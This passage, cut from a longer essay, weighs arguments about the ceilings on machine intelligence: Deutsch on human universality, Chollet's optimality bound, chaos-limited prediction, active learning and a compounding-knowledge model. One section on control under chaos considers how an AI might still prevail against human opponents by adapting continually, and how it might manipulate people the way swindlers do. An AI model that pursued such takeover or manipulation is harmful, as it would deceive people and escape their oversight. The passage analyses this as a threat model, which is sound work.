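Deutsch answers that they could learn to, apart from those with damaged brains. He thinks a group that large cannot all have defective hardware, so the cause must be software, by which he means everything a person has learned, including what they value and want. He mentions a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Deutsch's relatives, who had to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never wished to speak. A person whose culture thinks in terms of pride and fear instead of logic would need to learn more than a new language,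 but Deutsch believes they could do that too.

Patel objects that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Culture alone does not easily explain this. Deutsch suggests that twins may share some trait, perhaps in their appearance, that leads adoptive parents to treat them similarly without realising it, and that this treatment could affect their IQs. Patel points out that researchers have not identified this trait, though it would have to influence parents in very different homes.

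Patel makes the stronger argument in this exchange. The trait might exist, but Deutsch gives no independent reason to believe it does. His case doesn't depend on it, however, because genes could make some people learn faster without putting any idea permanently beyond the others. Deutsch also accepts that software can be partly genetic and still open to change. A test score from one day doesn't measure what the same person could understand after decades of good teaching.

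### Truths that may be closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that people will probably never understand how the brain produces consciousness. In a 1989 paper, he called a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn saw no reason to assume that people can grasp everything.

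McGinn also gave a specific reason for thinking that consciousness lies beyond human understanding. People can observe experiences only by looking inward and neurons only by examining a brain, and he argued that neither source could supply the concept that connects the two. In his view, the connection is an ordinary fact of nature that a different kind of mind might understand.

Harris argues more generally that evolution did not prepare human intuitions for things that are very small, very large, very fast or very old. People have understood some of these things anyway, which Harris regards as a happy accident that may not continue. Quantum theory departs so far from everyday intuition that people's success in understanding it is good evidence against a low limit on human understanding. It is weaker evidence that there is no limit, because people can count only the theories they have found.

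Deutsch's main reply is that anyone could say that any unsolved problem is beyond human understanding. He told Patel that one could equally suppose that a humanoid robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier and was reciting prepared remarks. Nobody could refute this on the spot, but it would still be a bad explanation. Deutsch wants an account of why something is impossible, like mathematicians' proofs that certain statements are undecidable. In the book, he says a realm that only superhumans could explain is like the Greek myth of Persephone.

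This is a good answer to Rees, who names neither a particular idea that people could never grasp nor exactly what would stop them. It works less well against McGinn, who names both. McGinn's obstacle may not be real, since physicists have formed many concepts of things they cannot perceive. But anyone who makes this objection accepts that McGinn has offered an explanation and disputes whether it is right. The comparison with myth also fails against him, because he believes the answer is part of nature.

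In another exchange, Harris and Deutsch discuss Deutsch's belief that people with the right knowledge can do anything the laws of nature allow. Harris describes two surgeons on an island with a friend who has appendicitis. They know how to operate, but everything on the island is as soft as cheese, so they cannot make a scalpel. Deutsch agrees that perhaps no knowledge could save the friend there. Similarly, the laws of nature could allow some mind to understand a fact that people cannot understand with their current brains. Deutsch's remedy would be to improve the brains.

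### What the argument rules out

Deutsch's argument works best against the idea that some purely intellectual tasks are impossible for humans in principle. With unlimited time and memory and the right instructions, a person could carry out any calculation that a machine could, though the physical limits of the human body remain.

The argument does not cover feats that are impossible in practice, as Deutsch's own travelling salesman example shows. A civilisation cannot rely on being able to answer an opponent in principle if it needs 32,000 years and the opponent needs 17 minutes.

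It is harder to say whether some ideas would be beyond people even if someone showed them. Deutsch gives good reasons to ask for evidence before believing this of any particular idea, but he has not proved that no such ideas exist. His last resort is always to improve the brain, but a capability ceiling is a limit on a given kind of mind. If people needed implants or rearranged neurons to understand an idea, it was beyond the kind of mind they had before.

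## The case that the world, not the mind, sets the limit

Someone who rejects Deutsch's argument can still doubt that machines will do much better than people at most tasks, because the tasks themselves may limit performance. If an outcome is partly random, or there is little evidence about it, a mind that has already drawn everything useful from the evidence gains nothing by becoming more intelligent.

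### Making a ball rounder

Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring skills. In March 2026 he argued on social media that this efficiency has a maximum. Alex Towell's blog post *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes his central claim that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." Chollet compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Unlike a tower, which can always get another floor, a ball that is already almost perfectly round can't be improved much.

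Chollet grants that even clever people fall somewhat short of the maximum, and that machines have greater speed, larger working memories and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools.

In simple cases, statisticians can calculate exactly how accurate an estimate from a given amount of data can be. Neil Lawrence's *Information, Energy and Intelligence* (2026) cites this limit, called the Cramér–Rao bound. Suppose you want to know how often a slightly bent coin lands heads. After 100 tosses, the typical error of any unbiased estimate is at least about five percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 tosses. A genius who knows nothing else about the coin can do no better than a schoolchild who counts the heads.

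The schoolchild is at the limit for coins, but nobody knows how close people are to the limit when they study a genome or an economy. If they extract 90% of the useful information, a perfect learner could extract only a ninth more. If they extract 1%, it could extract a hundred times as much. Both cases are consistent with Chollet's claim that a maximum exists, so his claim that people are near it needs separate evidence.

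Chollet distinguishes a learner's efficiency from the skill it can eventually reach, so his argument applies mainly to how much a learner gains from each observation. It gives a reason to expect only modest improvements in that efficiency, but doesn't settle how far the limit on capability could rise.

Towell raises two objections. The first relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Towell infers that human thinking suits the problems our ancestors faced and must be poor at others. This argument is weak because the average includes imaginary worlds with no patterns, while people need to learn about only the actual world, which has plenty.

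His second objection is better. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can think about only around seven at once, and some patterns do not show up in any small group. If somebody tosses 500 coins and pays out whenever the number of heads is even, no seven of the coins give any hint about the payout. Studying small groups of coins would never reveal the rule, though a person who already knew it could easily apply it with a pencil, one coin at a time.

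Towell's real example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. The shape depends on interactions among up to thousands of components, and people had worked on the problem for decades with the help of supercomputers. AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had laboriously determined, so its success depended partly on their work. Chollet could add that AlphaFold is a tool people built, but unlike a notebook, it finds the pattern for them.

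### Power from tools

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think the effects of AI depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that "intelligence" is the wrong thing to measure. Like Henrich and Muthukrishna, they trace the growth of human power to knowledge and technology, since human biology has changed little. In that sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lacked technology.

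The history supports part of this, since it shows that a species can become vastly more powerful without better brains. But we can't conclude from it that better brains would add little, because no group with much better brains has ever had the same tools. Somebody also has to invent the tools, and a more capable mind might invent better ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that games give people the wrong idea of how much room there is to outperform humans. In their view, machines beat people at chess largely because of speed, and most real tasks require neither long, fast calculations nor very quick reactions. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest.

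They predict that machines will far outperform people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They think many other tasks have high irreducible error and that people already perform them about as well as possible. Others can test this prediction on two tasks they name, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

It is hard to tell how much of a forecast's error is irreducible. A forecaster sees only the total error, which mixes bad luck with bad reasoning and missing data. The irreducible part also depends on who is observing. One participant in a discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* points out that a person cannot predict a fair coin toss, but a robot watching the spinning coin with a high-speed camera can. If people have long tried and failed to improve a forecast, that is some evidence that it can't be improved, but they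 would also have failed if they had all missed the same thing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who work with its help. It is very hard for a machine to win this comparison. They accept that in chess, a person working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. The team then plays superhuman chess, but the person contributes nothing to the moves. The comparison is useful for asking who will hold power, since people may keep control of the machines they use, but we learn little from it about the limits of a human mind.

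The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a related argument that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less with long-term ones, where everybody relies on rules of thumb. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives.

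AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, offers another explanation for the data. Companies may select chief executives partly for charm, and may have to accept a little less intelligence to get it. Good rules of thumb are also hard to find, so a better mind could still have better ones. AI Impacts concludes that a superintelligence's advantage in long-term planning may be smaller than people expect, but is probably well above zero.

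### Superintelligence and perpetual motion

Lawrence, who works on machine learning at Cambridge, compares today's promises of superintelligence with the 1925 promises of perpetual-motion cars. Just as an engine cannot produce work without using energy, a mind cannot store unlimited information in a finite memory, learn faster than its data allow or compute without using energy.

One of these limits is Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lawrence takes a low estimate of the brain's computation, 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each operation erases one bit, a year of computation at that rate needs at least about 100 joules. The brain uses about 600 million joules a year.

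By these figures, the brain uses millions of times the minimum energy. Even at Lawrence's highest estimate, 10¹⁸ operations a second, it uses thousands of times the minimum. Real machines cannot get near the minimum in practice, because they also have to move data and they waste some energy. Still, the calculation is evidence against the conclusion that humans are close to a physical limit.

The comparison with perpetual motion is an argument against the possibility of an infinite mind. But surpassing humans doesn't require infinite speed or perfect efficiency, just as building a car that outruns a horse doesn't require perpetual motion.

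### How chaos limits prediction

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the entire future from them. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), Lawrence points out that Laplace went on to say that people need probability because they lack this knowledge. Perfect prediction would take complete laws, complete data and enough computation, and for some processes there may be no quicker way to find the result than to run every step. Lawrence wonders whether this could become a proof that such an intellect is impossible, but says he doesn't know.

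Chaos theory gives a more definite limit. A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* to argue that some tasks have a low ceiling for any mind, however much memory and computing power it has.

Suppose an observer measures the starting state with a small error δ. After a time t, the error has grown to about δe^(λt), where λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, measures how fast errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the observer can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the length of time for which the forecast is useful:

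T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, large improvements in measurement bring small improvements in forecasting. If the starting error becomes a thousand times smaller, T grows by ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. Since the error doubles every ln(2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ, the gain is only about ten doubling times. If errors double every hour, a thousandfold improvement extends the forecast by about ten hours, and a millionfold improvement by about twenty.

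Heninger (2023) works through an idealised game of pinball. A ball moves without friction among three disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and placed 5 centimetres apart. Two balls that start on parallel paths with a tiny gap between them strike the curved side of a disk at slightly different angles, so they leave in slightly different directions and drift further apart on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the gap by at least five, which is twice the distance between the disks divided by their radius.

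A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it a thousand times more precisely adds about four more. Another thousandfold improvement reduces the starting error to the width of an atom, but two balls that start that far apart are 2.4 centimetres apart after 12 bounces, so one could hit the centre of a disk while the other misses it.

Beyond this point, better instruments don't help. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the ball's position more precisely would make its velocity less certain, and the error would grow from that uncertainty instead. Heninger expects that a superintelligence could predict the eighth bounce better than people can, because it might build better cameras and smoother machines, but it could not predict the twentieth.

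### Why the weather may have a fixed horizon

In the formula, every improvement in the data lets us predict somewhat further ahead. This may not hold for the atmosphere. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that some fluids have a limit on how far ahead they can be predicted, which no improvement in measurement can extend as long as some error remains.

The atmosphere contains whirls of air of many sizes, from gusts to storm systems a thousand kilometres wide, and the smaller ones change faster. An unnoticed error in measuring the gusts soon spoils the forecast for a thundercloud, and days later the forecast for a whole storm system. Forecasters can measure smaller and smaller whirls, but errors spread faster from smaller whirls, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

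In the standard theory of turbulence, errors spread from small whirls to larger ones, and each step takes about 63% as long for whirls half as wide. Suppose, for illustration, that the last step, up to the largest storm systems, takes four days. The step before it takes 2.5 days, the one before that 1.6, and so on. The total never exceeds about 11 days, however many steps forecasters add by measuring smaller whirls.

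The largest motions in the real atmosphere do not follow this theory closely, so the fixed horizon is plausible but unproved. Heninger and Johnson report that the simulations of 2023 become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than historical averages for the same place. Forecasts can still improve within the horizon, and AI models have improved them for hurricanes.

Some longer forecasts remain possible despite chaos. We can predict that next July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day that month. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such statistical patterns. But in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably, so even this kind of forecast fails.

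### Steering without long forecasts

Expert pinball players are a counterexample to Heninger's claim that people can't plan a consistently successful strategy for a system they can't predict. Heninger partly recognises this in the article. The players catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it, and avoid the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. A participant in the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* says professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue.

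Frequent correction also makes long forecasts unnecessary. Suppose a player could nudge Heninger's ball after every bounce and wanted to keep it within 2 centimetres of a chosen path. The error grows about fivefold between nudges, so each nudge only needs to be accurate to about 4 millimetres. Planning all 12 bounces in advance would require accuracy to the width of an atom. In the formula, T only has to be longer than the time between corrections.

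Engineers already control unstable systems this way. A controller needs to predict less when it can act more often. The hot gas in a fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but fast automatic controls hold it in place without needing much intelligence. A pendulum will even balance upside down if its pivot vibrates quickly enough.

An agent can also make a forecast unnecessary. Someone who wants hurricanes to do less damage could change the insurance rules that encourage people to build on exposed coasts. This works whichever storms arrive, so they wouldn't need to predict each storm months ahead, which is probably impossible.

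Control also has limits, because the agent must be able to observe the system, act on it and keep doing both. AI Impacts notes that people can influence weather by seeding clouds, but anyone who wanted to control it would have to adjust their plan every day as new errors grew. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that opponents can adjust their plans too. If they react faster, they may be able to undo a clever intervention without understanding it. Chaos is therefore a good argument against stories in which an AI says one carefully chosen sentence and wins years later through the events it set off, but a much weaker argument against an AI winning by staying involved and adapting.

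Influencing people also does not require exact prediction. AI Impacts reports that errors in simulating chaotic activity in neurons typically grow large in less than a second, so an AI probably could not test thousands of messages on an exact simulation of somebody's brain. But swindlers manage without one by watching how the victim responds and adjusting what they say.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects more generally that if chaos is common and planning requires prediction, the argument should count against human achievements as much as a machine's. But people have found enough order in the world to build aircraft and cure diseases. To show that machines could not go much further, a sceptic would have to show that people have already found most of the order there is. Chaos theory can't establish this, and the steady growth of human science makes it unlikely.

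### Patterns too diffuse for people to grasp

Some people who accept that increases in individual intelligence may bring diminishing returns still expect machines to do things people cannot. They agree that an AI may never be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing a restaurant. But a machine can combine human-like judgement with a computer's ability to copy itself, work with huge amounts of data and notice tiny details.

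The knowledge inside a factory is one example. The German company Zeiss makes extremely smooth mirrors for the machines that print computer chips, and no employee could explain the whole process. Each knows a different set of small tricks, often without being aware of them. An AI that watched every worker and read every sensor might collect these tricks and test improvements. It would need only the ability to attend to all the employees at once, not deeper insight than they have. But the factory would still limit how quickly it could run the tests.

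A bolder suggestion is that nature contains regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but orderly enough for a machine to use. Supporters call these *cloud laws*, and their main example is language. Linguists and programmers tried for decades, with little success, to write rules that would let a computer converse naturally. Language models now converse well, although nobody can state the rules they follow. Economies, plasmas and turbulent air might contain similar patterns, and a model might use them to predict or control these systems without giving anyone a theory of how they work.

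Adding more scientists might not help find these patterns. A group can divide up a problem only if its members can grasp the pieces and describe them to each other. If a pattern depends on thousands of weak influences at once, any piece small enough to explain may be too small to show the pattern. Chollet's claim that people can make up for their limits with tools would then hold only for tools that find and use the pattern themselves.

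But language is a poor example of an ability people lack. Children learn to speak fluently without being able to state the rules of grammar, so human brains already use this cloud law. People only lacked a way to write it down for a machine. AlphaFold is a better example, because nobody can look at a long list of amino acids and sense how the protein will fold.

There may also not be many such laws. Each would have to describe behavior too complex for people to capture in simple laws, but not so chaotic that nobody can predict it. Turbulence may be partly too chaotic, since a model could learn how turbulent air behaves on average but could not predict a particular gust for long. Engineers also already control many poorly understood systems by measuring each deviation and correcting it, as a thermostat does, and a cloud law would add little where that is enough.

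Whether using a cloud law would be a qualitatively new capability depends on whether it must be impossible for people in principle or only in practice. Somebody with unlimited time and paper could carry out the model's calculations by hand, so it would be possible in principle, but it could easily be impossible in practice. If no group of people could find or apply the law without a machine, the machine would have an ability that human minds lack, even if it reasoned no better than a person about anything else.

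A model's capability would be new in the strongest sense only if people could not understand the pattern behind it even when shown it. The pattern would have to have no shorter description that a person could follow. Nobody has shown this for language or protein folding, and researchers may yet find simpler principles inside the models. Until they do, people can check that a prediction is right and use it without knowing why it is right.

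## How learning speed could raise a ceiling, and when it compounds

Even if performance far above human level is possible, a mind that learns faster might only reach the same level sooner. To reach a higher level, it would have to gain something from its speed that a slower learner never gets. The two main ways this could happen are that a better learner can choose more informative observations, and that what it learns can make its later learning faster. Both have limits, which we can calculate in simple cases.

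### Finding a break with 20 tests

Imagine an undersea cable made of 1,048,576 one-metre sections, one of them broken. An engineer can test any joint to see whether a signal from the shore reaches it. If it does, the break is further out; otherwise, it is nearer the shore.

An engineer who tests joints at random needs about 1.6 million tests on average to find the joints at both ends of the broken section. Working outwards from the shore takes about half a million. Testing the middle joint, then the middle of whichever half contains the break, and so on, takes only 20 tests, because halving 1,048,576 sections twenty times leaves one.

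No mind can guarantee finding the break in fewer than 20 tests. Each test has two possible outcomes, so 19 tests can produce at most 2¹⁹, or 524,288, different sequences of outcomes, which is too few to tell all the sections apart. A lucky engineer might find the break in two tests, but nobody can average fewer than 20 if every section is equally likely to be broken.

Switching from random tests to halving makes the search almost 80,000 times as efficient. No method can beat halving, so a superintelligence can do no better than a schoolchild who knows the method. Chollet expects intelligence in general to have a similar limit.

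But the limit of 20 applies only to yes-or-no tests. Engineers can send a pulse of light down an optical cable and time its reflection from the break, which gives them the distance in one measurement. So a mind that is no better at choosing tests could still find the break with fewer of them by inventing a more informative test.

Knowledge also reduces the number of tests needed. If the engineer learns that a ship dragged its anchor across a stretch of 1,024 sections, ten tests are enough.

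### When choosing the questions helps

Computer scientists call this *active learning*. An active learner chooses which examples to have labelled, while a passive learner takes labelled examples as they come. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the standard result for finding a threshold, such as the point where the cable goes dead. To reach an error rate of ε, a passive learner needs a number of labels that grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, while an active learner that uses halving needs a number that grows only with log(1/ε). Making the error rate a thousand times smaller therefore requires about a thousand times as many labels for the passive learner, but only about ten more for the active learner.

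*Activized Learning* (2011) describes how to convert any passive method for finding thresholds into an active one. The program collects m unlabelled examples, sorts them and finds the threshold by requesting log₂(m) + 1 labels. Since the labels change only once in the sorted order, it can fill in the rest and pass the full set to the passive method. With about a million unlabelled examples, it needs only 21 labels from a human expert.

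In other problems, clever questions don't help. Lecture notes from the University of Washington contrast finding a threshold with finding a needle in a haystack. Suppose one of 1,048,576 codes opens a lock, and the lock gives no sign of how close a wrong code is. Each failure rules out only one code, so finding the right one takes about half a million attempts on average. Greater intelligence can't improve on that average, which anyone can achieve by keeping a list of the codes already tried.

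Some problems start like the lock and then become like the cable. Suppose a drug works only within a band of doses that spans a thousandth of the possible range. A researcher may need about a thousand tests to find any dose that works. The researcher can then locate each edge of the band to within a millionth of the range in 20 tests, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) uses this kind of problem to show the value of stating a current guess and asking for a counterexample. The researcher might guess that no dose works, and a colleague who knew of one that did would name it. This can make learning exponentially faster than asking about one dose at a time. It is a small example of compounding, because one fact speeds up later learning. It also shows that a learner's speed can depend on having a good teacher.

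Errors make all of this slower. If one cable test in ten gives the wrong result at random, each test provides about half as much information, and finding the break reliably takes at least about 38 tests on average. If half the results are wrong, no mind can learn anything from the tests.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made a much bolder claim about how much a mind could learn from a few observations. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the average person has an IQ of 140, and people notice the stars flickering in a pattern aimed at Earth. The pattern carries one bit a second. After a month and a half it has delivered 4,194,304 bits, which form a single picture, and then it stops for ten years.

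People use the time to study the picture. They work out that it probably shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and after a few more pictures they know much of the physics of the senders' world. The senders think far more slowly, so almost no time has passed for them, and they are still trying to teach humanity the word for "rock".

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still consider Newton's theory more likely, but general relativity would be "under direct consideration". It might even guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

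Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much can be learned from data. On average, one bit of data cannot rule out more than half of the remaining probability, just as one test cannot rule out more than half of the cable. But 20 halvings are enough to pick one section out of a million, and a single picture in the story contains four million bits. Yudkowsky thinks people wrongly assume that any limit must be close to what they are used to. His counterexample is a supernova, whose power is limited but far beyond anything in ordinary experience.

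The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replies that most of the bits in a video of an apple have nothing to do with gravity. titotal grants that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the changes could reveal that it was a solid three-dimensional object. A third frame could suggest that it was accelerating. But the 21st frame adds little to the first 20, and the 2,001st adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. More data of the wrong kind doesn't help.

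According to Newton, all masses attract each other, so two apples side by side should drift together. titotal calculates that two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, this would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's own figure is a tenth of that, because of an error in dividing by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times as hard. Averaging over a huge number of videos might not reveal the attraction, because two apples close together also change the flow of air between them, which could push them together or apart.

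A reasoner who knew nothing about the Earth would therefore see two objects that fall at the same rate and have no visible effect on each other. It could suppose, for example, that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture. The evidence that favoured general relativity over Newton's theory is even harder to obtain. It includes a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

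titotal ends with a trick. The essay invites readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass for clues to the laws of physics, then reveals that both are computer graphics. The programs that produced them contained neither theory of gravity.

Whether titotal has refuted Yudkowsky depends on what counts as considering a theory. Yudkowsky's standard of efficiency is *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and gives simpler ones more weight. Each extra bit needed to write a hypothesis down halves its starting weight. Suppose, for illustration, that general relativity takes 100 more bits than Newtonian gravity. It would then start out about 10³⁰ times less probable. The two theories' predictions for a falling apple differ by far less than one pixel, so the frames would not change that ratio. The ideal reasoner would be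 considering general relativity by the third frame, as Yudkowsky says, but it would have been considering it before it saw the apple.

A better argument for the claim is that the frames contain other clues. Shadows and colours carry information about light, and the laws of light led Einstein to special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time. But an ordinary camera records only three broad bands of colour, with a lot of noise, and nobody has shown that this would be enough. titotal also treats one clue in the example as a difficulty. Einstein's work on general relativity started from the fact that different objects fall at the same rate, and he noticed that someone in a closed room could not tell gravity from the acceleration of a spaceship. But he could already build on a century of careful experiments on electricity and light.

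titotal is right about the apple. But titotal also thinks an AI could have worked out the laws of physics "way, way faster" than people did if it had the results of the same experiments, and this is much of what Yudkowsky wanted to show. The experiments matter because a mind behind a webcam is a passive learner. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in the 1790s, he used balls of about 160 kilograms in a draught-proof enclosure, so that gravity was almost the only thing that could move his apparatus. It was a very well-chosen question. A superintelligence might need fewer such questions than people did, but it would still have to ask them and wait for the answers.

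### A model of compounding

Knowledge can speed up later learning. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, experts learn what good performance should feel like, which helps them notice their own mistakes. Strong chess players see a familiar group of pieces as a single unit, leaving more working memory for the rest of the board.

A simple model shows when this leads to a higher ceiling. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from measurements of real minds:

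dK/dt = aK^φ − δK

K is how much the learner knows, and dK/dt is how fast that amount changes. The learner's speed is a. The exponent φ is how much knowledge helps learning. At φ = 0 it makes no difference, and at φ = 1 somebody who knows twice as much learns twice as fast. The forgetting rate, δ, is the share of their knowledge the learner forgets per unit of time.

If φ is below 1, forgetting eventually catches up with learning, because a learner who knows more also has more to forget. Knowledge stops growing when

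aK^φ = δK

Dividing both sides by δK^φ gives K^(1−φ) = a/δ, so the ceiling is

K = (a/δ)^(1/(1−φ))

Suppose φ is 0 and a learner gains 10 units of knowledge a year but forgets 10% of what it knows. At 100 units it forgets as much as it learns. A learner twice as fast can reach 200. At φ = 0.5, with the same speeds and the same rate of forgetting, the slower learner's ceiling is 10,000 units and the faster one's is 40,000. The more knowledge helps, the more a doubling of speed is worth:

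| φ | Effect on the ceiling of doubling a |
|---|---|
| −1 (knowledge makes learning harder) | × 1.4 |
| 0 | × 2 |
| 0.5 | × 4 |
| 0.75 | × 16 |
| 0.9 | × 1,024 |

If two learners start with the same small amount of knowledge, the ratio of the faster learner's knowledge to the slower one's starts at one and climbs towards the figure in the table. An early lead can therefore grow and become permanent. At φ = 0.5 and 10% forgetting, a learner that starts with almost no knowledge takes about 14 years to pass the ceiling of a learner half as fast.

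When φ = 1, a learner that learns faster than it forgets has no ceiling, and its knowledge grows exponentially. If it learns even slightly slower than it forgets, its knowledge fades away. When φ is above 1, a learner that gets past a certain point would reach infinite knowledge in a finite time, which is a sign that the model no longer applies.

If learners forget nothing (δ is zero), they have no ceiling, and doubling a only halves the time it takes to reach each stage. The slower learner reaches in 80 years whatever the faster one reached in 40.

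Learning speed matters again when lifespans are limited. If both learners die after 40 years, the slower one only gets as far as the faster one did halfway through its life. If they began with almost no knowledge, the faster one's final knowledge exceeds the slower one's by the factor in the table. A machine that neither forgot nor died could pass any individual human by continuing to learn after that person's death, even if it learned no faster than a person.

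Civilisation is harder to surpass than a single person because it outlives its members and writes down much of what they learn. In the model, a faster machine would mostly learn the same things sooner. But a person still has to learn what others have written down before adding to it. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in a 2009 paper on the "burden of knowledge" that as knowledge accumulates, researchers have to study for longer or specialise more narrowly. Suppose it takes 15 years to master a field. Somebody with a 45-year career could master three, but would then have no time left to use them. A mind that learned ten times as fast could master all three in under five years and spend the next 40 combining them. Teams of specialists can do some of this combining, but they may miss ideas that occur only to somebody who knows all the fields.

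The model leaves out limits that come from the task. Once the engineer has found the break, there is nothing more to learn about its location. Sixteen times as much knowledge may not necessarily bring sixteen times the performance, and in a chaotic system it might bring very little. A learner also can't raise *a* just by thinking faster if it has to wait a year for the result of each experiment.

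### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists use a similar equation for the growth of knowledge in whole societies. In Charles Jones's 1995 model, the rate of new ideas depends on the number of researchers and on A^φ, where A is the stock of existing ideas. Some ideas make later discoveries easier, as calculus and the microscope did, which raises φ. But if researchers find the easiest ideas first, later ones are harder to find, which lowers φ and may make it negative.

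*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with its results. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so growth per unit of research effort had fallen by a factor of 41.

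Their estimates correspond to a φ of about 0.8 for chips and about −2 for the economy as a whole. At these values, a permanent doubling of every researcher's output would eventually multiply the number of transistors on a chip by 32, but would raise the economy's productivity by only about 25%. Both gains would put progress between 10 and 14 years ahead of schedule, because transistor counts were growing by about 35% a year and productivity by less than 2%. φ depends heavily on what we choose to count as knowledge, and there is no agreed unit for minds.

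These estimates are evidence against a runaway in which ideas alone make research faster and faster, since that would require a φ of at least 1. But if the same trend held, researchers a thousand times as productive would still gain about ten doublings, or 100 to 140 years of progress at the usual rate. Someone a century ahead of an opponent has capabilities the opponent lacks, even if the opponent would eventually develop them.

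The estimates also describe how researchers performed as their numbers grew. A mind that was better at choosing problems or inventing instruments might not reach diminishing returns as quickly. Nobody has data on such minds, so the best evidence about differences in learning speed comes from comparisons between people.

### How much students differ in learning speed

*An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) found that most students learn at nearly the same rate. The study used educational software records of 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students, in 27 datasets. The students ranged from elementary school to college and studied subjects including mathematics, languages and science. The software gave them further instruction after a mistake.

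For each student, the researchers estimated how much they knew at the start and how much they learned from each attempt. Progress was measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. Typical students got about 65% of answers right on the first attempt and needed about seven attempts at a skill to reach 80%.

Initial knowledge affected the number of attempts students needed to reach 80% much more than learning speed did. A student at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed about 13 attempts, while one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. Among students with the same initial knowledge, one at the 25th percentile of learning speed needed about 8 attempts and one at the 75th needed about 7.

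In the model's terms, students differed little in a. φ must also have been close to zero in these lessons, because students who differed greatly in what they knew still learned at nearly the same speed. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found the same thing in chemistry, using more than 612,000 student interactions with an online course at two-year colleges. Students well prepared in mathematics started ahead on topics that used a lot of it, but learned those topics no faster than the others.

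Small differences in speed can still matter if knowledge helps learning over a longer period. A student who needs 7 attempts instead of 8 learns about 14% faster. That would raise the ceiling by 14% at φ = 0, but by about 70% at φ = 0.75. A few attempts at one skill in a carefully designed course cannot show how much ten years of physics helps somebody learn more physics.

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali confirmed the finding with more than 15,000 students in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, though all three work for Carnegie Learning, which sells tutoring software. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) also found it, in 7,161 students. The middle half of them differed by up to 15.32 percentage points in initial knowledge, but by only up to 0.26 points in how much they learned per attempt.

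But Lee, Klotz and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (2026) that the size of the differences depends on which attempts researchers include. They obtained 26 of the 27 original datasets and reproduced the published result. They then kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, which was possible in 20 datasets. The estimated spread in initial knowledge barely changed, but the estimated spread in learning speed rose in 18 of the 20, by a median of 118%.

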